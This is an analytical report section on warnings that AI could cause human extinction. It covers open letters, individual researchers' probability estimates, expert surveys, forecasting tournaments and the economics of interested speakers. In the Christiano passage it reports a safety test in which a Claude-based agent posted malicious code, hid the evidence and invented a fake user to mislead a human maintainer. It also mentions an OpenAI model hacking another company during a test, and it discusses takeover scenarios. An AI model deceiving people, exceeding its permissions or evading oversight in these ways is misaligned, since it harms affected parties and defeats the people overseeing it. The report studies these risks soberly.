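Unlike the Doomsday Clock's board, many AI researchers have warned that AI could end humanity, in four large signed statements and a growing number of individual declarations. Because these warnings are about a rare global risk, they bear on this report's question more directly than tornado or flood warnings do. But the oldest is less than four years old, and events have not yet shown whether any of them is right.

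### A call for a six-month pause

The first of these warnings was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety protocols. The institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean to stop all AI research or take existing products off the market.

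The letter was much less exact about the danger. It described AI with human-competitive intelligence as a source of "profound risks to society and humanity". The signers asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood the media with propaganda. They gave no probability or date for any of these outcomes.

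Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories a week after the letter's date, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. The institute's page now shows 31,810, but no pause followed the letter.

### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety released its single-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that the short statement was meant to "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion". Anyone who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI deserved priority could sign, whatever they thought should be done about it.

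The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Besides Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading labs, the signers included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign.

The center that organised the warning was also the first to exaggerate it, in a press release published the same day. Its headline described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signers had agreed only that AI should be a priority alongside nuclear war and pandemics. Two dangers can both deserve priority even when one is far less likely than the other.

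### A call for prohibition

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It used the term for AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The signers called for a ban on developing such AI until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. An accompanying paragraph listed concerns from economic obsolescence to human extinction. It also noted that many leading companies aimed to build superintelligence in the coming decade, but this timeline was the companies' target rather than the signers' forecast.

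More than 800 people had signed the call to halt superintelligence development when it launched, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's website later showed 134,015 signatures. The institute's newsletter named Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signers, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Kate Bush and eight Nobel laureates. The coalition is broad, but because anyone could sign, the total mostly measures public support for a ban.

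Even prominent signers read the text differently. Russell told the Daily Beast that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, although the text uses the word "prohibition". His reading is defensible, because the prohibition would end once the two conditions were met, but a reader would not have guessed it from his signature alone.

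### Employees ask for a way to slow down

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) all worked for leading AI companies. The statement appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 names. The total soon reached 1,171 and was over 1,300 by early September. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had officially endorsed the statement.

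The employees wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that AI capabilities would then advance faster than people could understand or control, and argued that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

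In 2023, the pause letter's signers wanted training to stop immediately. Three years later, with far more capable models in use, the insiders asked only for the means to slow down if that became necessary. Heads of leading labs signed this text and the extinction sentence, the only two that didn't ask anyone to stop anything. A later section considers how the signers' commercial interests affect their credibility.

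### What a signature shows

In *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the pause letter's early signers why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and to nearly all the early signers connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

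Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

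They signed because they wanted AI development to slow down in some way and thought a public letter would help. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, wanted to get regulators' attention, and others wanted to reach the public. Asked what worried them, many talked about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. Only a few shared the institute's focus on threats to human existence. One of them, James Koppel, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

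The signers agreed with more of the letter than these quotations suggest. Two of its four questions were about propaganda and job losses, so a signer worried about either agreed with part of the text. The signers differed from the letter mainly on its request and on the fears of losing control of AI that drew the headlines.

The study has weaknesses, most of which its authors admit. It was coursework, about three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and those who did may have been unusually keen to explain their reservations, so it can't show what share of all signers had doubts. But it shows that several respected experts signed a warning while rejecting its main request, so a signature is poor evidence that the signer agrees with any particular line in it.

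A signature on the one-sentence statement is easier to interpret because the statement contains so little to reject, but it also commits the signer to less. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign in good faith. In general, the public learns more about the danger from a longer text, but less about what each signer believes. The organisers of Pacing the Frontier partly addressed this by publishing signers' personal comments beneath the statement, 76 of them by one count. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google wrote more conditionally that if AI would be as transformational as electricity, the world should be intentional about how it is introduced.

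The four lists also overlap. Russell signed the first three statements. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, signed the first two, and in his interview with the students he talked about political manipulation and careless engineering. Amodei signed the extinction sentence and Pacing the Frontier. Repeated signatures have some value because they show that these people have not changed their minds, but counting each signature as a new expert would exaggerate the support.

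### Numbers and dates in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press. Coxon was reporting what other people thought, and he gave no probability. He wanted companies to coordinate more, and did not want safety decisions left to their internal discussions (Kanchwala, *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*).

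Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human goals, replied within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He considered the risk from existing models low. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend).

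Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, signed the extinction statement in 2023. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) wrote that such claims were hardly new in AI circles and that this one gained traction because safety researchers inside the labs backed it up. That seems right, since Coxon had described what insiders believed and a senior insider confirmed it under his own name the same day.

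Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). He gave no date, so the estimate could cover the next five years or the next hundred.

Paul Christiano's warnings in November were the most detailed. In Toronto he supported his three-year claim by citing a recent test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Field, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public software site, hid the evidence and invented a fake user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. Constantin reports that a week later Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he was also alarmed by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced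 in about a month.

Christiano put the odds of a takeover at about even over three years and roughly 10% over one year. He said the one-year risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, unless the industry slows down.

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes the one-in-three figure as the chance of an AI system powerful enough to overthrow the government, not the chance that one does. A takeover is also different from extinction. Christiano said in Toronto that many people would be reasonably likely to die during or soon after a takeover, but that it would end human self-determination even if people survived. Comparing his coin-flip estimate with Hubinger's 10% therefore mixes two events, two timeframes and two assumptions about how fast AI develops.

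He spoke as a private citizen. He asked for a halt to improving training algorithms until security is better, and conceded that this request does not have wide support. He expects the security work to take months, possibly a year.

### What would count against each warning?

| Warning | States a priority? | Probability | Date for the danger | Request | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
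| Pause letter (March 2023) | Only by implication | None | None | Stop training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Proof that developers can understand and control their models |
| Extinction sentence (May 2023) | Yes | None | None | Treat the risk as a global priority | A convincing argument that the risk is negligible |
| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | Only by implication | None | None | Ban development until two conditions are met | Good evidence that superintelligence can be controlled |
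| Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) | Only by implication | None ("a real risk") | None ("could be close") | Develop tools for slowing down | Automated research that barely speeds up progress, or that people can easily control |
| Coxon (September 2026) | No | None ("could") | End of the decade | Coordination between companies | Evidence that his colleagues don't believe it |
| Hubinger (September 2026) | No | More than 10% | September 2036 | None | Survival until 2036, but only slightly |
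| Christiano (November 2026) | Yes | About 50% at full speed | November 2029 | Stop improving training algorithms until security is better | No takeover by then, despite full-speed development |

From 2023 to 2026, the most prominent warnings shifted from describing AI risk as a general priority to giving percentages and deadlines. Part of the reason is surely that experts became more alarmed as AI improved, but the warnings also shifted from joint statements to individual ones. More than a thousand people can agree that a risk is real, but they would never agree on a number, so numbers almost have to come from individuals. The signed statements show no similar shift. Neither the pause letter in 2023 nor the employees' statement in 2026 gave a probability.

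Numbers make a warning easier to hold to account, though by less than one might expect. Suppose an expert gives a probability $p$ that disaster will happen by a certain date, and a sceptic gives a probability close to zero. If the date passes quietly, the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

For an estimate of exactly 10%, the factor is about 1.1. Someone who found Hubinger and a sceptic equally believable in 2026 should therefore still give Hubinger's view a 47% chance of being the better one after ten safe years. For Christiano's 50% estimate, the factor is 2, but it applies only if development continues at full speed. Irving's estimate has no date by which it can be checked.

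Forecasts about AI capabilities can be checked sooner than forecasts of human extinction, which no one would be alive to confirm. By November 2027 it should be reasonably clear whether anyone has built superintelligence. If nobody has, and AI development hasn't slowed, that will be some evidence for the sceptics and against Christiano's one-in-three estimate. The next section covers how accurate experts' forecasts of this kind have been so far.

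### How "could" became a deadline

Hubinger's short reply contained three qualifications: the figure was a lower bound ("more than 10%"), it covered ten years, and it was his personal view. News organisations reported some of these qualifications and omitted others.

CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, kept the lower bound but left out the time frame. McGreevy's Fox Business article, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026), kept both. Maxwell's headline changed "more than 10%" to "10%". The first sentence of The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has Hubinger's "within the next decade", but the line under the headline has "within the decade", which most people would take to mean by about 2030. Brown (2026) also writes, in *How AI could trigger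 the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that AI might exterminate humanity "within the decade", a view the article's summary attributes to people in the industry.

The worst example is the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, which combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributes both to Coxon, who gave no number. The bullet points directly below it have the attributions right. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while the same risk spread over the time before 2030 is about 3% a year, so the headline roughly triples the annual risk.

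The experts made this mistake easy to make. Hubinger began by saying that Coxon was correct, so a reader could fairly assume that he was endorsing the end-of-decade date too. "Decade" can also mean the next ten years or the 2020s.

In a similar case, Christiano said in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. In the subheading of Wells's article, this became "AI will probably kill most of us". But the most likely of many possible causes can still have a probability below 50%.

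The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) argues in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that a date adds a separate claim to a warning. Even if dangerous capabilities exist by 2030, people would be extinct by then only if someone also deployed those capabilities and every safeguard failed. Davila Montenegro wants editors to keep words like "could" in headlines and to explain whether a number comes from a model or from somebody's judgement. This is good advice, but it puts nearly all the responsibility on editors. Coxon chose to mention the end of the decade, and anybody who writes a short post with a date and the words "kill us all" can predict that those parts will be repeated.

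The distortion could damage experts' credibility later. If people remember 2026 as the year when experts announced that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and 2030 passes peacefully, they will count the warning as a false alarm, although neither Coxon nor Hubinger made that prediction.

### A clock for AI

An ongoing risk gauge could in principle avoid some of these problems, because its keepers can revise it as the evidence changes. The Swiss business school IMD has run one, the *AI Safety Clock*, since September 2024. It is meant to show the risk of "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", by which IMD means autonomous AI systems that operate without human oversight and could cause significant harm.

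IMD follows technical and regulatory developments and assesses AI on three dimensions. It defines sophistication as how advanced AI is at reasoning and solving problems, autonomy as its ability to work without human input, and execution as its ability to affect the world, including through infrastructure, social networks and weapons.

IMD's clock moved nine minutes closer to midnight in its first year, so it must have started at 29 minutes. The largest single move, four minutes, came in September 2025 and put it at 20 minutes (IMD, 2025). In March 2026 it moved to 18 minutes, and IMD (2026) cited better language models, the spread of autonomous agents, and AI in critical infrastructure and military systems. It was still at 18 minutes in early September, after OpenAI had disclosed in July that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. IMD updates the clock only every few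 months, so it can miss important events, as the Doomsday Clock missed the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

This clock has a clearer subject than the Doomsday Clock because it covers one technology and has stated criteria. But all three of its dimensions describe what AI can do, not how well people can control it. Capabilities rarely decline, so the hand is unlikely to move back unless regulation improves enough to outweigh them. A world with very capable and very well controlled AI would be safe, but these dimensions would still put it close to midnight.

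The settings are also hard to reconcile with what individual experts say. The AI Safety Clock's 18 minutes is further from midnight than the Doomsday Clock has been at any time since 1947, yet Christiano thinks a takeover within three years may be as likely as not. The two clocks use different scales, so their settings don't contradict each other, but the public can hardly be expected to know that. At its average pace of 11 minutes in 18 months, the AI Safety Clock would reach midnight in the second half of 2028. IMD makes no such forecast, and to avoid appearing to make one it will have to move the hand more slowly, as the Bulletin did when it began counting in seconds.

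## How much do experts agree about AI extinction risk, and how good are their forecasts?

The signers of the one-sentence statement of 2023 agreed that the risk of extinction from AI deserves priority, but they disagree widely about how large it is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates of "P(doom)", researchers' slang for the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe for humanity. Among the signers, Hinton has said 10 to 20%, Bengio 20%, Amodei 10 to 25%, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, more than 80%. Across the whole field, estimates range from effectively zero to 99.9%, which computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given.

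These numbers, like the individual warnings of autumn 2026, come from different dates and are based on different definitions of disaster. Well-known people are also a poor sample of a profession, because journalists seek out those with striking views. Researchers can use surveys to ask everyone the same question about extinction.

### What researchers say when asked for a probability

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports an early survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The experts put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. This was not an estimate of extinction risk, because a bad outcome need not kill anybody.

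The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, paid those who took part, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% responded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues analysed the 2,778 replies in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2024 results were still unpublished in October 2025.

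Each respondent in 2023 answered one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the version about future AI advances in general, 5% for the version limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for the version about humans being unable to control AI. All respondents also answered a broader question about "extremely bad outcomes", with extinction as the example. The median answer to that question was 5%, the same as in 2016.

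Those medians are inconsistent, because AI ending humanity through a loss of control can't be more likely than AI ending humanity by any route. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but adding a short phrase about control apparently doubled the median.

Answers also varied widely. The mean for the 100-year version was 14.4%, nearly three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and almost half of that group, or about a third of all respondents, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is at least twice the median and covers a much shorter period.

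### The critics and Grace's answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build AI that outperforms humans at everything. He also doubted that most respondents did a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Others objected that AI Impacts takes money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has promoted concern about extinction risk.

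Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the people who do reply are more junior or more eager to be heard.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has good evidence on this last point. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she looks separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of passion for the subject, and their median was also 5%. She responds to the concern about funding by saying that money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias.

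Between 6% and 8% of the researchers invited would put the risk at 10% or more even if all of the 85% who didn't respond thought it was zero, an extreme assumption that nobody believes. That minimum is over a thousand published AI researchers.

The objection that forecasts depend on the wording of the question is harder to answer. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every *occupation*, they put the 50% date at 2116. A 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, found an even larger effect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) reports that people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the researchers instead asked for a "1 in X" chance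 and supplied examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, the median fell by a factor of 750,000, to about one in 15 million.

Grace replies that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that, to her knowledge, only one study has found the effect, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. These are fair points, but they don't establish which format gets closer to what people believe. The lightning example may have lowered answers just as the percentage scale raised them, and many respondents may have had no definite opinion before being asked.

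Even a sincere estimate of extinction risk can mean different things to the speaker and the audience. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the same figure for the next generation of aircraft.

Grace concedes that the predictions vary so much that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, and that it is unclear how many had literal extinction in mind. She mainly defends the survey on the grounds that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried, and the results proved them wrong. A 5% median is enough to refute that claim, but not to decide whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

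### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys avoid some of these faults by asking about events with a threshold and a date. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 1,400 members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers they gave in May and June 2026 to a question about catastrophes caused directly by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

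The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. The figures for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Extinction would be less likely than such a catastrophe, which could kill a tenth of humanity and leave more than seven billion people alive.

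The panel members also explained their reasoning, which partly answers van Erven's objection about mechanisms. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to take protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of the world's population.

Christiano's estimate is far from the panel's median. A takeover is a different event from mass death, and he spoke in November, after five more months of AI progress, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1% and about 50%. There is more agreement about lesser harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's median was 35%.

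*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) went further in replacing the single number by having each of its 272 experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for every risk. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The sample leans towards people who work on AI safety and governance because participants needed experience or publications in those areas.

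Researchers give more alarmed answers to questions about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. But people can want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to extinction, as the signers of the 2023 pause letter showed.

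A much-quoted figure from 2026 seems to contradict all of this. On 21 April, *Nature* published Elizabeth Gibney's article on whether the louder warnings of AI doom are realistic. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), Gibney cited a preprint by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, in which 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry.

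One of the team describes the survey in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The researchers put an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", to over 4,000 people in more than 90 countries, and Karanam sorted most of the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk had 3.4%. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% the disempowerment of humans, so the fears behind the extinction statement make up at most about 8%. (The true share is probably lower, because one answer could fall under several headings.)

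The 3% measures what comes to mind first. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% and thinks large-scale fraud is certain could answer "fraud" and be counted among the 97%. No worry reached 11%, so a low share doesn't mean researchers dismiss a danger. The answers also date from 2025 at the latest, before the warnings of autumn 2026. Grace points out that only 4% of those invited took part and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. She runs the rival survey, but a 4% response rate is still a serious weakness.

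### Do experts worry more because they know more?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field investigated why Yampolskiy is nearly certain of disaster while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the risk at effectively zero. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

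Their opinions tended to cluster around two views. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and were likely to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field treats these as distinct worldviews, but his evidence is correlations between answers, which would look much the same if most people held views somewhere in between.

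The camps also overlap. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Field also asked people how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. Only 21% knew at least fairly well what instrumental convergence is, the claim that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Those who knew it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). The survey also covered scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the people who knew this term, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

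Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. That is possible, but it is at least as plausible that people who already worry about AI go into safety research or read about it, and learn the vocabulary there. Knowing the vocabulary is not evidence that the worry is justified. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to attribute their concern to unfamiliarity.

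The correlation is also small. Squared, it comes to about 5%, so familiarity accounts for very little of the disagreement. The handful of safety researchers, about ten people, could have produced most of it. They scored roughly 1.5 standard deviations below everyone else on whether the risks are overstated. Suppose they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence. With $p$ as their share of the sample, that difference alone would give a correlation of

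$$r \approx -p(1-p) \times 1.5 \times 1.5 \approx -0.19$$

even if familiarity made no difference at all among the other respondents. Most of these safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme on AI safety, which also funded the study.

Field's own experiment counts somewhat against the idea that knowledge changes people's views. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and found no clear effect on their views. The test was weak, because only 87 people reached that stage and a few minutes' reading isn't the same as knowing a literature. But Grace's much larger sample fits the same conclusion, since researchers who had barely thought about the subject had the same median estimate as everyone else. On this evidence, self-selection explains the link better than insight does. A study that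 followed sceptics through a long course on AI safety could provide stronger evidence.

### Experts against superforecasters

When experts disagree, one can compare their track records. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate, and others were superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the evidence that superforecasters stay accurate covers several years of geopolitical questions. Forecasts of human extinction by the end of the century cover a much longer period and a very different kind of event.

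Participants worked through four stages, in which the organisers rewarded them for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy. The two groups still finished far apart. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the AI experts said 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%, according to figures from The Economist in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

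Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so even a devastating war would not count if enough people survived on remote islands. This definition helps explain why the estimates are low, but not why one group's are eight times the other's. Individuals differed far more than the groups did. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* puts the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates for AI extinction between about one in a million and 37%.

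The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that events had settled by September 2025. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
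| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The ratios are likelihood ratios in favour of the experts. The four results are not independent, because they all reflect language models improving faster than almost anyone expected. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but together they are probably worth little more than a single row of the table.

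Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but part of that advantage may come from a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own field. Climate experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

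The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters beat neither a simple rule that nothing would change nor one that current trends would continue.

### From benchmarks to extinction

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found correlations close to zero. People who did well on the settled questions were about as worried about extinction as people who did badly, so the record so far gives no reason to trust either the more worried or the less worried forecasters over the other group.

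The reason is that an extinction estimate depends on both the chance that someone builds extremely powerful AI and the chance that it then kills everyone. Benchmarks mainly provide evidence about the first. Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.38% by assuming a 50% chance that such AI is built this century. If it is certain to be built, the estimate should double to 0.76%, still only a quarter of the experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it, and none of the settled questions tested that.

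The superforecasters have since changed their minds about how fast AI will advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% success rate in 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, two years earlier than the median expert did.

Pessimists can be good short-term forecasters too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey in which three-quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The participants' median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly right. This record should give more credence to their warnings that AI will be very capable by a certain date, but it is much weaker support for their view of what happens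 afterwards.

More questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The extinction estimates can never be usefully scored, since even humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1.03. Anyone choosing between the two estimates before then will have to judge the arguments behind them.

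## Should a warning be believed when the speaker has an interest in it?

Few people can judge the arguments about AI extinction risk for themselves, so many look at who is speaking and what that person stands to gain. Jacob Coxon evidently expected this when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, because he assured readers that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, using models in which one person knows something and another has to act on it.

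### What an interested speaker can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel analysed cheap talk between an expert and a listener. The expert observes how serious a danger is and sends a message about it, with no direct penalty for misreporting. The listener then decides how strongly to respond. Both want a bigger response to a bigger danger, but the expert always wants somewhat more than the listener would choose with full information. Crawford and Sobel proved that such an expert can't credibly convey the exact level of danger. At best, the listener learns which of several bands it falls in, and there are fewer bands when their aims are further apart.

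Suppose the danger is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100. The listener wants precautions that match the danger, and the expert wants 10 points more. If the listener believed every number, an expert who saw a danger of 30 would report 40. The listener would learn to subtract 10, the expert would add another 10, and soon the listener could learn nothing from the numbers.

Two vaguer messages can survive, "low" for any danger below a threshold $t$ and "high" for any danger above it. A listener who hears "low" prepares for the middle of the lower band, $t/2$, and one who hears "high" prepares for the middle of the upper band, $(t+100)/2$. An expert who sees a danger of exactly $t$ must have no reason to prefer either response, so the expert's ideal, $t+10$, has to lie halfway between them:

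$$t + 10 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2} + \frac{t+100}{2}\right), \quad \text{which gives } t = 30$$

The expert therefore reports "high" 70% of the time, and the listener who hears it prepares for a danger of 65. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) gives results for several sizes of gap, which the table converts to the 100-point scale. The last column shows how much of the listener's average squared error the messages remove, compared with hearing nothing.

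| Gap between their aims | Most bands possible | Top band | How often the expert reports it | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 47–100 | 53% | 81% |
| 10 points | 2 | 30–100 | 70% | 63% |
| 20 points | 2 | 10–100 | 90% | 27% |
| 25 points or more | 1 | 0–100 | Always | None |

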